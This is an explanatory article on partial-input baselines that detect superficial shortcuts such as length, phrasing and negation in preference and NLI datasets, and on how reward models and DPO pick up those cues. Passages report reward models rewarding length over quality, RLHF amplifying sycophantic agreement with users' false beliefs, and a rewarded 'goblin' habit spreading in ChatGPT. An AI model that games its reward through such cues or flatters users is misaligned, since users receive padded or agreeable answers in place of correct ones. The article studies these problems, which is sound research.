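# Partial-input baselines for detecting superficial shortcuts in preference datasets

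## What is a preference dataset, and what is a shortcut in one?

A preference dataset is a collection of preference pairs, each containing a prompt (what a user typed), two responses to it, and a label that marks one response as chosen and the other as rejected. Developers train chat models on tens or hundreds of thousands of such pairs, partly because people find it easier to pick the better of two answers than to write an expert answer, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues observed in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023). An automatic check can replace human comparisons where an answer is simply right or wrong, as in much of mathematics, but nobody has a comparable check for whether a story is engaging.

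A partial-input baseline is a test for shortcuts in a preference dataset. The tester hides part of every record, trains a classifier on what remains, and measures how often the classifier picks the chosen response. If it does well with the prompt hidden, a model can learn to predict many of the labels without judging whether either response answers the prompt. Researchers borrowed the test from natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another.

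In an invented example, the prompt asks how long to boil an egg for a soft yolk. One response reads, "About six minutes, counted from when the water boils. Then put the egg in cold water so that it stops cooking." The other reads, "Boil it for twelve minutes." A rater who knows that twelve minutes gives a hard yolk picks the six-minute answer. A rule that always picks the longer response makes the same choice without using any information about eggs.

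### Who supplies the labels

The labels in a preference dataset often come from people, who may be paid annotators. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a dataset of over 40,000 pairs that more than 6,400 paid annotators worked on. Three to five of them judged each pair independently. The team kept the three judgments that agreed best and discarded pairs on which even those three diverged widely. Other datasets take their labels from the users in the conversation. *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova, 2026) works with two of these, PRISM and Community, in which users rate the responses to their own messages.

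The Stanford Human Preferences dataset uses upvotes to measure preference. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) explains that the dataset contains 385,000 pairs of comments on Reddit posts, and that the preferred comment in each pair is one that was posted later than the other but scored higher. The timing condition makes sense because older comments have had longer to collect votes.

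In UltraFeedback, several language models supply four responses to each prompt, and another AI model, GPT-4, scores them. In the version with two responses per prompt, according to *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025), the highest-scoring response becomes the chosen one and a random one of the other three becomes the rejected one. The AI labellers in *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) follow nearly the same written guidelines as the human annotators. Some datasets are labelled without anyone comparing the responses. For RLCD, which Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) use in *A Long Way to Go*, the dataset's makers prompted a model for a good response and for a bad one (by adding an instruction to be unhelpful, for example), then labelled the responses according to those instructions.

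These sources do not agree especially well. In *When Data is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) ran an independent scoring model over five open datasets, and in four of them it scored the chosen response higher in only 70–80% of pairs. They suspect arbitrary labels and near-identical responses, which surely explain some of the disagreement. But the scoring model also learned from preference data, so part of the gap may be its own error. AI labellers can be biased too. Wang and colleagues note that GPT-4 tends to favour its own responses. A figure like "60% of chosen responses are the longer ones" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing who chose them. Reddit voters, paid specialists and GPT-4 might all favour longer responses, for different reasons, or only one of them might.

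Most developers of frontier models do not disclose their preference pairs, so outsiders can test only open datasets for shortcuts.

### How a reward model learns from pairs

A reward model is usually a language model that outputs a single number instead of text. It takes a prompt and one response, and training is supposed to make the number higher for responses that people prefer. The labels contain winners and no numbers, so something has to connect the two. Most developers use the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952:

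P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the gap between the scores. Equal scores give a probability of 50%. A gap of 1 gives about 73%, a gap of 2 about 88%, and a gap of 3 about 95%.

Training adjusts the reward model so that the recorded labels become as probable as possible. In practice that means minimizing this loss, averaged over all pairs:

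loss = −log P(chosen beats rejected) = log(1 + e^−gap)

Here the gap is the chosen response's score minus the rejected one's. The loss is 0.69 at a gap of 0, 0.31 at 1, and 0.13 at 2, and it keeps falling as the gap grows. The loss depends only on the gap, so in the egg pair, a reward model can get the same reduction in loss by scoring correct boiling times higher or by scoring long responses higher, as long as the gap widens by the same amount.

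Even a small imbalance can matter. Suppose that some responses open by complimenting the question, that the compliment adds nothing of value, and that in pairs where only one response has it, that response is chosen 60% of the time. A reward model that ignored everything else in those pairs would reach its lowest loss by adding a bonus of log(0.6/0.4), about 0.41, for the compliment. The average loss on those pairs would drop only slightly, from 0.693 to 0.673, but training would still favor the bonus.

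Both responses in a pair share the same prompt, so any part of a response's score that depends on the prompt alone cancels out of the difference between the two scores. A reward model can therefore learn only from differences between the responses, and the prompt helps only by determining which of those differences should count. A model that never learned to use the prompt could still lower its loss on every pair where some general feature of the responses predicts which one was preferred.

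Verhoeven and colleagues studied which pairs account for reward models' improvement. They trained the same small model on 25 random subsets of each of their two datasets and compared its confidence in a pair's label when the pair was in the training data and when it was not. When users had rated one response far above the other, including the pair in training raised the model's confidence steeply. On unseen pairs, the difference in users' ratings had little effect on confidence except at the extremes. The researchers think the model memorizes pairs it already gets right and neglects difficult ones, because widening the gap between its scores for the two responses in an easy pair is a safe way to lower the average loss.

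Two methods use preference pairs to train a chat model. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a reward model on the pairs and then adjusts the chat model to produce high-scoring responses, with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) has no separate reward model. It trains the chat model on the same pairs with the reward model's loss, but scores a response by how much more probable the chat model makes it than the starting model did.

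### Shortcuts, artifacts and the test for them

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on test data resembling the training data but fail when conditions change. For example, a network that detected pneumonia in X-ray scans had learned to recognize hospitals from cues such as a metal token visible on the scan, and combined that with how common pneumonia was at each hospital. It did surprisingly badly on scans from new hospitals. The paper also uses "shortcut features" to mean whatever in the data makes such a rule possible, which is the useful sense for studying datasets. In this sense, a shortcut is a feature that predicts the label but isn't what the label is meant to measure. In preference data, the features most often suspected of being shortcuts are formatting, verbosity, tone and stock phrases, which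 *DynaCF* (2026) treats as surface properties, and length is the best known.

The phrase "meant to measure" is hard to apply to preference data. A metal token is clearly not a symptom, but a preference label records what somebody liked, and people may really like lists or detail. Singhal and colleagues grant that longer responses can be more informative, in which case it is fair to reward length. Calling length a shortcut is therefore partly a claim about the label's purpose. A developer who wants correct and useful answers should worry about length to the extent that it predicts the label where the extra words add nothing. A classifier can show that length predicts the label, but not what the label was meant to measure.

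An annotation artifact is a shortcut created by the way a dataset was made. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, used the term for patterns that crowdworkers left in sentences they were asked to write. Wang and colleagues point out an example in RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models. In some of its mathematics pairs, the chosen response puts its final answer in a typeset box, while the rejected response puts it after a heading. A reward model could get those pairs right by detecting the box. Not every shortcut is an annotation artifact. If well-informed answers are longer than ignorant ones wherever people answer questions, length will predict the label however carefully the dataset is made.

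Reading records one at a time will not expose an artifact, because no single record looks wrong. The pattern appears only in aggregate, which is the point from which Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, begin. Their recipe for the test has four steps:

1. Decide which part of the input to keep.
2. Cut every training and test example down to that part.
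3. Train a new model from scratch on the reduced training set.
4. Score it on the reduced test set.

The classifier must be trained from scratch on the visible half of each record to measure how well that half predicts the label. Giving half a record to a finished reward model would mostly test how it handles missing text. If the two responses appear in random order, guessing yields 50% accuracy, so a score reliably above that means the visible half carries information about the label.

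A preference pair offers several things to hide. Applied to the egg pair, the main options look like this:

| What stays visible | What the classifier gets |
|---|---|
| Both responses, no prompt (a response-only baseline) | The six-minute answer and the twelve-minute answer, with no word on how the yolk should be |
| One response, no prompt (also response-only) | "Boil it for twelve minutes", to class as chosen or rejected |
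| Lengths (a length-only baseline) | 21 words and 5 words |
| Layout | Two plain sentences and one, with no lists, headings or bold type |
| First words | "About six" and "Boil it" |

If the user had asked for a hard yolk, twelve minutes would have been the better answer, so the correct label depends on the prompt, which is hidden from the classifier. A response-only classifier that did well on thousands of pairs like this one would have to be using something other than how well the response fits the prompt. (For some pairs the prompt hardly matters, since a garbled response is bad whatever the question was.) *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) cautions that this test can show that a cue is present in the data, but not that any particular model relies on it.

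### Why a small skew matters

If a model relies on a cue, optimization can greatly enlarge the effect. Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, measured response lengths in two datasets with human labels. In Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless dialogues, chosen responses averaged 79.6 tokens (words or pieces of words) and rejected ones 75.7. In a set of summaries of Reddit posts, the averages were 37.9 and 35.2. These differences, about 5% and 8%, are small compared with the spread of lengths within either the chosen or the rejected responses. After DPO training on these data, a model with 2.8 billion parameters wrote answers twice as long on average, well outside the usual range of lengths in the datasets.

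This is less surprising given the mathematics of optimization. Rafailov and colleagues give the exact solution to the problem that RLHF and DPO both try to solve: the ideal trained model multiplies the starting model's probability for each response by e^(score/β), then rescales so that the probabilities sum to 1. Here β is the weight of the penalty for drifting from the starting model. Suppose that the starting model opens with a compliment 10% of the time, and that compliments add the earlier bonus of 0.41 to the score but are otherwise unrelated to it. Although the labels favour compliments by only 60 to 40, the share of responses with a compliment rises to 20% with β at 0.5, 87% with β at 0.1, and 99.7% with β at 0.05.

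Park and colleagues used the same three values of β and also got longer answers as β shrank. The share of responses containing a compliment can't exceed 100%, but length has no such limit. A score that rises with length can therefore keep pushing the model to write responses longer than any in its data, where no rater has judged whether longer is still better.

That example depends on the assumption that compliments are unrelated to the rest of the score. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) derives the general condition for a habit to spread, using agreement with a user's false belief as its case. Under light optimization, a habit spreads if responses that show it score higher on average than those that don't. Under heavy optimization, the few highest-scoring responses dominate, and the effect can reverse. If the starting model almost never shows the habit,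 there is little to amplify. So a shortcut in the labels does not guarantee a visible change in behaviour. In the paper's computational experiments, though, the score gaps were common and behaviour drifted in every configuration tested.

Collecting more pairs helps less and less as a dataset grows. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) build on a finding by Gao and colleagues that as a model optimizes a learned score, its true quality first rises and then stalls or falls. They find that the amount of optimization a dataset can support grows only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so going from 10,000 pairs to 100,000 adds about as much as going from 1,000 to 10,000. Their setting was favorable because the large reward model that supplied the labels also served as the standard of true quality, so the labels had no systematic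 bias relative to that standard. In a dataset with a shortcut, the labels do have such a bias, and new pairs from the same source repeat it.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. Staff traced the habit to a reward signal meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the datasets they audited, the signal scored responses with "goblin" or "gremlin" above other responses to the same problem. The personality accounted for only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", and during training the words also became more common in samples without it. OpenAI says the reward for creature metaphors was particularly high, so the case is better evidence that a rewarded habit can spread to other contexts than that a small reward can start one. The company removed the signal and filtered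 its training data, but GPT-5.5 had begun training before anyone found the cause, and employees noticed the same habit as soon as they started testing the model in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool.

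## How were shortcuts found in natural language inference data?

In natural language inference (NLI), a system gets two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the hypothesis is definitely true given the premise (entailment), definitely false (contradiction) or possibly true (neutral). *Performance Impact Caused by Hidden Bias of Training Data* (Tsuchiya, 2018) gives the example hypothesis "Two children are swimming in the pool". The label is entailment if the premise is that two boys are swimming in the pool, contradiction if two women are swimming there, and neutral if two girls are playing basketball. Because the label depends on the premise, a classifier that gets only the hypothesis should do no better than guessing. In 2018, three research groups found that such classifiers did much better than guessing on the most popular datasets.

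### How crowdworkers wrote the hypotheses

The Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI) has about 550,000 training pairs. Crowdworkers read the caption of a Flickr photo and wrote three new sentences, one for each label. MultiNLI, a later dataset of about 425,000 pairs, used the same procedure with premises from fiction, letters, telephone calls and other sources.

Gururangan and colleagues give the example of a caption about a woman selling bamboo sticks who is talking to two men on a loading dock. SNLI pairs it with three hypotheses, which amount to this:

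- Entailment: the loading dock has at least three people on it.
- Neutral: the woman sells the sticks to support her family.
- Contradiction: she is not accepting money for the sticks.

All three labels are correct, but each sentence also reflects a quick way to write something that fits its label. A worker can keep a sentence true by making it vaguer, make it merely possible by adding a purpose, and make it false by inserting "not". When workers write thousands of sentences in these ways, vagueness, purpose clauses and negation predict the label.

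The workers started from a label and wrote text to fit it. In most preference datasets, someone judges finished responses instead, although RLCD also starts from the label.

### Hiding the premise

Hiding part of the input slightly predates the NLI studies. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, took the idea from work on the Story Cloze Test, in which a system reads a four-sentence story and picks the better of two endings. Schwartz and colleagues had set a new record on that test in 2017 by ignoring the story and classifying the endings by writing style.

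The three 2018 studies used different classifiers. Tsuchiya used Naive Bayes, which multiplies together how often each word of the hypothesis occurs under a given label and picks the label with the largest product. Gururangan and colleagues used fastText, an off-the-shelf program that treats a text as an unordered collection of words and word pairs. Poliak and colleagues modified InferSent, a neural network for NLI, to read only the hypothesis. All three studies compared their classifier's accuracy with the majority baseline, which is the accuracy from always giving the most common label.

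| Study | Dataset | Majority baseline | Hypothesis only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gururangan and colleagues | SNLI | 34.3% | 67.0% |
| | MultiNLI (same genres as training) | 35.4% | 53.9% |
| Poliak and colleagues | SNLI | 34.3% | 69.0% |
| | MultiNLI (same genres as training) | 35.5% | 55.5% |
| | SPR | 65.4% | 86.6% |
| | SICK | 56.9% | 56.9% |
| Tsuchiya | SNLI | 34.3% | 63.3% |
| | SICK | 56.7% | 56.7% |

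SICK's sentences also describe photos and are about as long as SNLI's, but its makers produced them by applying hand-written rules to existing sentences. Tsuchiya suspects that this difference explains why SICK showed no sign of shortcuts. Poliak and colleagues tested ten datasets and beat the majority baseline on six. Their largest relative gains were on the two datasets with hypotheses written by crowdworkers, but they found no general rule linking how a dataset was made to its score.

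Their other datasets show that a high score can reflect different things. In SPR, a program turned older annotations into hypotheses, such as whether a participant in an event was sentient. The classifier correctly accepted that some experts were sentient and rejected that a campaign was, which requires knowing what the words mean but not seeing the premise. In another dataset, FN+, the makers replaced single words, and the bad replacements often broke the grammar. Poliak and colleagues checked 50 hypotheses that their classifier had correctly labelled as not entailed and found that 20% were grammatical, compared with 88% of 50 correctly labelled as entailed.

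Later hypothesis-only scores on SNLI vary considerably. ELECTRA-small, a small network, scored 57.7% in *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) and 61.6% in Román Jaimes's *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025). BERT, a larger network, reached 72% in another study. A hypothesis-only score is therefore best read as the minimum that the hypotheses reveal about the label, since a better classifier might extract more.

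### Which words give the label away?

An accuracy of 67% does not say which cues produced it. To find them, Gururangan and colleagues scored each word by its pointwise mutual information (PMI) with each label:

PMI(word, label) = log [ p(word, label) / (p(word) × p(label)) ]

This equals the log of p(label | word) / p(label), so a word that occurs equally often under every label scores 0. Rare words are a problem because a word that occurs only once in the dataset has a single label 100% of the time and gets the highest possible score. Gururangan and colleagues therefore added 100 to each word's raw count under every label. For a word that occurs once, in a contradiction, the counts become 101, 100 and 100, and the share of contradictions falls from 100% to 34%. A word that occurs 1,784 times, always in contradictions, still has a share of 90%.

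The top words for entailment included "outdoors", "instrument" and "animal", which are safe generalizations of a beach, a guitar or a dog. For neutral, they were mostly added details, such as "tall", "sad" and "favorite". For contradiction, they included "nobody" and "no", but also "sleeping", which contradicts almost any activity, and "cat", probably because many of the photos show dogs. The instructions may have encouraged some of these annotators' habits. In the worked example, two dogs running through a field became animals outdoors (entailment), puppies running to catch a stick (neutral) and pets sitting on a couch (contradiction).

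Hypothesis length was also a cue. Half of the SNLI hypotheses with 12 or more tokens were neutral, and about half of those with five or fewer were entailments. Workers seem to have written some entailments by deleting words from the premise. Among entailed hypotheses, 8.8% contained only words from their premise, compared with 0.2% of the others.

No single word accounts for much of the 67%, because even the most predictive words are fairly rare. Poliak and colleagues therefore listed words with a high p(label | word) and ranked them by frequency, since a common word affects accuracy more. *HypoNLI* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2020) extended the search to patterns of up to three words with gaps between them. In SNLI, hypotheses containing "dog", then any one word, then "sleeping" were labelled contradiction 97.5% of the time. A classifier using only such patterns reached 64.4% accuracy, compared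 with 60.2% for one using only single words.

### Testing one feature at a time

PMI gives a ranking but no point at which to stop worrying. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, replaced the ranking with a significance test. They begin from a strong assumption, that in a language-understanding task no single feature should carry any information about the label, and then measure how far each word departs from it:

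z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀) / n)

Here n is the number of times the word occurs, p̂ is the share of those occurrences with a given label, and p₀ is the share expected by chance, which is 1/3 in SNLI. The denominator is how much p̂ would typically vary by chance.

Suppose a word occurs in 90 hypotheses and 45 of them are contradictions. Then p̂ is 0.5, the denominator is 0.050, and z is 0.167 / 0.050, or about 3.4. That would be convincing if only one word were tested. But Gardner and colleagues tested 28,000 words, and at the usual 1% level about 280 would pass by chance. They therefore divided the 1% by 28,000 (a Bonferroni correction), which raises the required z to about 5. A word with a 50% share of contradictions needs roughly 200 occurrences to reach that threshold, while a word with a 35% share needs about 20,000.

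The test flags far more words than PMI does, including "for" and "to", the two strongest words for neutral. Whether such words matter is debatable. Román Jaimes treats them as noise. His example is "in the", which occurs 33,127 times in SNLI's training hypotheses, 42% of them in contradictions. An older score that multiplies PMI by frequency ranks "in the" above "nobody is", which occurs 1,784 times, always in contradictions. Román Jaimes instead multiplies PMI by the logarithm of the frequency, which ranks "nobody is" first and drops "in the" from the top of the list. But "in the" scores about 33 by the z formula, far above the threshold.

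Gardner and colleagues have some evidence that slight skews affect models. They gave a trained SNLI model inputs containing a single word and compared the 50 words with the highest z for a label with the 50 lowest. The high-z words raised the model's probability for their label by 8 to 15 percentage points. They acknowledge that one-word inputs are very unnatural, so the effect may differ in full sentences. I still agree with them about what to look for, because a weak cue in thousands of examples can affect training more than a perfect cue in a handful.

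In their simple model of how skews arise, a writer thinks of examples in which a feature is equally common under two labels, but discards a fraction r of those where it goes with the "wrong" one. For every example kept with the expected label, 1 − r are kept with the other, so the expected label's share becomes 1 / (2 − r). Discarding a third raises that share from 50% to 60%. Collecting more data from the same writer doesn't reduce the skew, but makes it easier to detect.

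For preference pairs, p₀ is 1/2. The empty compliment from the earlier example, chosen 60% of the time, would reach a z-statistic threshold of 5 after 625 pairs. The starting assumption is harder to apply to preference data, because a response that consists of an insult should lose for almost any prompt.

### Easy and hard test examples

If a dataset contains cues, the next thing to find out is how much of a model's success depends on them. Gururangan and colleagues proposed a way to estimate this:

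1. Train a hypothesis-only classifier on the training set.
2. Run it on the test set, and call the examples it gets right easy and the rest hard.
3. Train an ordinary NLI model on full examples.
4. Compare its accuracy on the easy and hard examples.

DIIN, the best of the three models tested, scored 86.5% on the full SNLI test set, 93.4% on the easy part and 72.7% on the hard part. On MultiNLI, it scored 77.0%, 87.6% and 64.1%, respectively. Tsuchiya made the same kind of split and found a similar drop for the better of two simpler networks, from 90.1% on the easy part to 65.6% on the hard part.

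Stronger models narrowed the gap but did not close it. Liu and colleagues tested RoBERTa, a network pretrained on large amounts of text, and it scored 82.7% on Gururangan and colleagues' hard examples, ten points above DIIN. Liu and colleagues also used their word patterns to build a stricter split, in which an example counted as hard only if every strong pattern in its hypothesis pointed to a wrong label. RoBERTa scored 75.8% on these hard examples and 98.9% on the easy ones.

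It is easy to read too much into these gaps. The hard examples still contain cues, but misleading ones, so a model that followed exactly the same cues as the hypothesis-only classifier would score 0% on them, well below the 33% from guessing. DIIN scored 73%, so it used the premise a great deal. Some hard examples are probably also difficult for other reasons or mislabeled.

### Mapping examples by how a model learns them

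Dataset cartography sorts examples without hiding any of the input. Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset Cartography*, train a model on full examples and, after each pass through the data (an epoch), record the probability it gives to each example's correct label. The mean of those probabilities is the example's confidence, and their standard deviation is its variability. With three epochs and invented numbers, the calculation looks like this:

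| Probability of the correct label | Confidence | Variability | Region of the map |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90, 0.95, 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.03 | Easy to learn |
| 0.20, 0.80, 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.24 | Ambiguous |
| 0.05, 0.10, 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.02 | Hard to learn |

Most of SNLI falls in the easy-to-learn region, while the hard-to-learn examples often have labelling errors. Swayamdipta and colleagues trained new models on different thirds of SNLI. Training on the most ambiguous third gave 92.2% on the ordinary test set, about the same as training on the full set (92.0%). On a separately written set of diagnostic examples, it gave 63.5%, compared with 61.8% for the full set and 60.4% for a random third. Each score is the best of three runs, so the smaller differences may not be meaningful.

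An example may be easy because it contains a cue or because it is a clear case, and the map does not distinguish between the two. Gardner and colleagues partly addressed this by running their z-test on the ambiguous examples, where far fewer words crossed the threshold than in a random sample of the same size. That fits the idea that cues are concentrated in the examples that models learn quickly.

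### When language models write the hypotheses

Hypotheses written by language models also contain shortcuts, so hurried crowdworkers are not the only cause. Proebsting and Poliak (2024), in *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference*, had language models write new hypotheses for a third of SNLI's training premises, using nearly the same instructions the crowdworkers had received. They then trained BERT on the hypotheses alone. Its accuracy was 72% on the human-written hypotheses, 86% on those by Mistral 7B, 91% on those by Llama 2 and 96% on those by GPT-4.

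Incorrect labels do not explain this. When the researchers checked 300 pairs from each source by hand, they agreed with 94.3% of GPT-4's labels and 92.7% of the human ones. But GPT-4's writing was repetitive. When asked to contradict a caption about two women hiking in the wilderness, it wrote that they were in a swimming pool. The phrase "swimming in a pool" appears in more than 10,000 of its contradictions, over a fifth of the total. Some of the give-away words came from the example in the prompt, much as the crowdworkers had picked up habits from the examples they were shown.

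The models' hypotheses also shared shortcuts with human-written ones. A classifier trained only on human hypotheses scored 88% on GPT-4's, higher than on new human ones. A longer follow-up, *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (Proebsting and Poliak, 2025), found that ten words could correctly classify over 60% of each model's hypotheses, whereas the best ten words for the human set barely beat the majority baseline. The three models are old, and the researchers deliberately left the output unfiltered, so current models with careful prompting may produce hypotheses with fewer shortcuts.

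Similar problems have appeared in multiple-choice tests. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, trained a small language model to pick the right answer without seeing the question. On MMLU, a test drawn partly from human exams, it scored 39%, compared with 25% for guessing. On MMLU-Pro, which has additional wrong answers written by GPT-4 Turbo, it scored 41%, compared with 10% for guessing.

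Hypothesis-only scores are much lower on a newer NLI dataset, *SEA-NLI* (2026), which covers Southeast Asian cultures. Two models with 27 billion parameters scored between 21% and 29% from the hypothesis alone, below the 33.3% that the paper gives as chance. But these are F1 scores, which penalize a model for neglecting a label. If they are averages over three equally common labels, always giving the same answer would score about 17%, so a result below 33% may only mean that the models kept repeating one label. Feng and colleagues also warn that a low partial-input score does not prove that a dataset is free of cues.

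### TruthfulQA

TruthfulQA is a set of 817 questions that can lead people to repeat common misconceptions. Its original multiple-choice version offered one true answer and several false ones for each question. In 2025, Turner and Kurzeja used two tricks on 256 of the questions to show that the true answer can often be identified from the answer choices alone.

The first trick is to eliminate any answer that implies another. If one option says that a song is about smoking weed and another says it is about smoking marijuana, neither can be the only correct answer. The second is to pick the odd one out, because the false answers tend to be variations on the same misconception. The researchers' decision tree applies both tricks and guesses at random among the options left by whichever trick leaves fewer. With the question hidden, the tree could reach 79.6% if someone applied the tricks correctly,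 compared with 22.4% for guessing and 60% for GPT-4 at its release. The 79.6% may be slightly too high because the researchers made an error when they first labelled the answers. When they had a language model apply the tricks, the tree scored 66.6%.

A new version of TruthfulQA, released in response, has one true and one false answer per question, the same form as a preference pair. With only two answers, a classifier can't look for the odd one out. Even so, Chandak and colleagues' classifier reached 83% accuracy on the new version without seeing the question, where guessing gives 50%. Part of that accuracy may come from knowledge, since some misconceptions are recognizably false regardless of the question.

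Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026), in *Judging by the Cover*, ruled out most such knowledge by using only six surface features of each answer, including its length, its hedging and its number of negations. A simple classifier with these features still distinguished true answers from false ones 68.9% of the time, or 62.5% without the count of negations. Negation is partly a legitimate cue, because the right reply to a misconception is often "no". The researchers have since released a cleaned subset of the questions.

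Of the 13 other datasets tested with the same six features, the worst result came from the question-answering part of HaluEval, a test of whether models can spot made-up answers. Given a randomly chosen correct answer and a randomly chosen made-up one, the classifier would rank them correctly about 97% of the time. The made-up answers averaged 11.2 words and the correct ones 2.3. Another benchmark, HaluBench, took 10,000 of its 14,900 test examples from HaluEval, and those examples have the same difference in length.

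## Can length alone predict the preferred response?

Picking the longer of two responses matches the preference label more often than chance. This rule is right in 52% to 63% of pairs on the general-purpose datasets below, and in about 67% on one set of legal documents. For comparison, some trained reward models are right in only 60% to 70% of the same pairs.

### The first measurements

In 2023, Singhal and colleagues tested the rule on three datasets labeled in very different ways. In WebGPT, people compared about 19,600 pairs of long answers to open-ended questions. The Stack Exchange dataset has 100,000 pairs of answers to technical questions, and upvotes determine which answer is preferred. RLCD has 40,000 pairs of short dialogue replies, labeled according to the instructions used to generate each reply. They also trained a seven-billion-parameter reward model on each dataset.

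| Dataset | Picking the longer response | Trained reward model | Recoverable share |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 55.7% | 61.5% | 50% |
| Stack Exchange | 59.6% | 70% | 48% |
| RLCD | 63.1% | 80% | 44% |

The recoverable share is the length rule's gain over 50% divided by the reward model's gain. For WebGPT, that is 5.7 / 11.5, or about half.

A high recoverable share means only that a model could have reached much of its accuracy by using length, so the WebGPT result doesn't show that half of what the reward model learned was length. If longer answers also tend to be more complete, a model that scored answers only on completeness would get many of the same pairs right as the length rule. The two accuracies also don't determine how many pairs the rule and the reward model both get right, which on WebGPT could be anything from 17% to 55.7% of all pairs. Finding out whether the model used length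 takes other experiments.

DPO's accuracy was even closer to the length rule's. The implicit scores of a DPO-trained model ranked the chosen response higher in 57% of WebGPT pairs, 62% of Stack Exchange pairs and 78% of RLCD pairs. On WebGPT and Stack Exchange, that is only one to three points better than picking the longer response.

### Do reward models use length?

To find out what their reward models had learned, Singhal and colleagues adapted dataset cartography, which maps examples by how a model learns them. They trained each model for five epochs and, after every epoch but the first, recorded the gap between its scores for the chosen and rejected responses in each training pair. They then binned the pairs by average gap and measured how often the length rule was right in each bin.

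Most pairs had an average gap near zero, so the models never learned to tell the two responses in those pairs apart confidently. When the models were confident, they usually favoured the longer response, whether they were right (a large positive gap) or wrong (a large negative gap). This pattern was clearest on WebGPT. The mistakes are stronger evidence that the models relied on length, because a model that judged quality directly would also score many longer responses higher, but it is harder to explain why nearly all of its confident mistakes would favour the longer response too.

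The reward models also tended to give newly generated responses higher scores when they were longer. When a chat model wrote eight responses to the same prompt, the correlation between a response's length and its score averaged 0.72 for the WebGPT reward model, 0.55 for Stack Exchange and 0.67 for RLCD. A correlation of 1 would mean that the score rose in a straight line with length. A larger reward model, with 13 billion parameters, was only slightly more accurate.

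A later experiment gives a rough idea of how much reward models rely on length. In *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on part of HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless dialogues. The chosen response was longer in 58% of their test pairs. An ordinary reward model based on Qwen2.5-7B was right in 80.7% of those pairs, but in only 56.9% of the pairs where the rejected response was longer. For a model based on Gemma2-9B, the figures were 80.9% and 47.6%, the second of which is worse than chance.

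The researchers then trained a small network to predict the reward model's score from length alone. The predicted score rose steeply up to about 100 tokens, then levelled off or fell slightly. They retrained the reward model with a penalty for any correlation between its scores and these predictions. The Qwen model's accuracy became much more even, at 73.6% when the chosen response was longer and 65.7% when the rejected one was. Its overall accuracy barely changed, from 70.1% to 69.8%, while the Gemma model's rose from 66.4% to 67.3%.

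The recoverable share for the original Qwen model is about 40%. Making the model much less dependent on length lowered its accuracy by only a third of a point, whereas the drop should have been several points if 40% were a causal share. Evidently the model had been using length on many pairs where it could have used something else.

### Rewarding nothing but length

Singhal and colleagues also tested what happens when reinforcement learning uses no learned reward at all. They replaced the reward model with a formula:

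reward = 1 − |length / target − 1|

The reward is highest when a response is exactly the target length, and it decreases as the response gets shorter or longer. The targets were 156 tokens for WebGPT (the starting model averaged 100), 250 for Stack Exchange (203) and 120 for RLCD (59). An automated judge of 12 simulated annotators running on OpenAI's models then compared each trained model's answers with the starting model's on 500 prompts per dataset.

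| Win rate against the starting model (average length in tokens) | WebGPT | Stack Exchange | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on the learned reward | 58% (230) | 58% (257) | 63% (94) |
| Training on length only | 56% (118) | 59% (252) | 64% (98) |
| No training, longest of eight samples | 48% (141) | 57% (249) | 52% (117) |

By this measure, a reward model trained on thousands of comparisons did about as well as counting words. The researchers warn that the judge itself may favour long answers, but the last row suggests that this is not the whole explanation. On WebGPT and RLCD, taking the longest of eight samples gave longer answers than training on length did, but those answers did much worse with the judge.

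So training on length must have changed something besides length. The researchers suspect that the penalty for drifting from the starting model contributes, because it discourages filler such as repetition and leaves more descriptive writing as the easiest way to reach the target length. When they removed the penalty, the win rates fell to 53%, 58% and 51%. Whatever the cause, a win over the starting model is weak evidence that a reward model has learned anything beyond length, since a formula based only on length produced nearly the same win rates.

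### Length in newer human comparisons

HH-RLHF is still in common use, and its overall skew towards length is small. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (Oprea and Bâra, 2026) found that chosen responses were longer by an average of 2.87 words, or 16 characters. Park and colleagues measured a similar difference of about four tokens. Adding response length as an input to Oprea and Bâra's best reward model raised its accuracy from 72% to 75%. A toxicity score helped more, raising it to 78%.

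Kirin (2026), in *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States*, measured how often the longer response was preferred, which an average difference in length does not show. It was preferred in 52.9% of the 8,552 test pairs and in 51.8% of 8,000 pairs held out from the training data. On those 8,000 pairs, a simple classifier that read a language model's internal activations reached 61.5% accuracy, so choosing the longer response achieved only about 16% of the classifier's gain over chance (50%).

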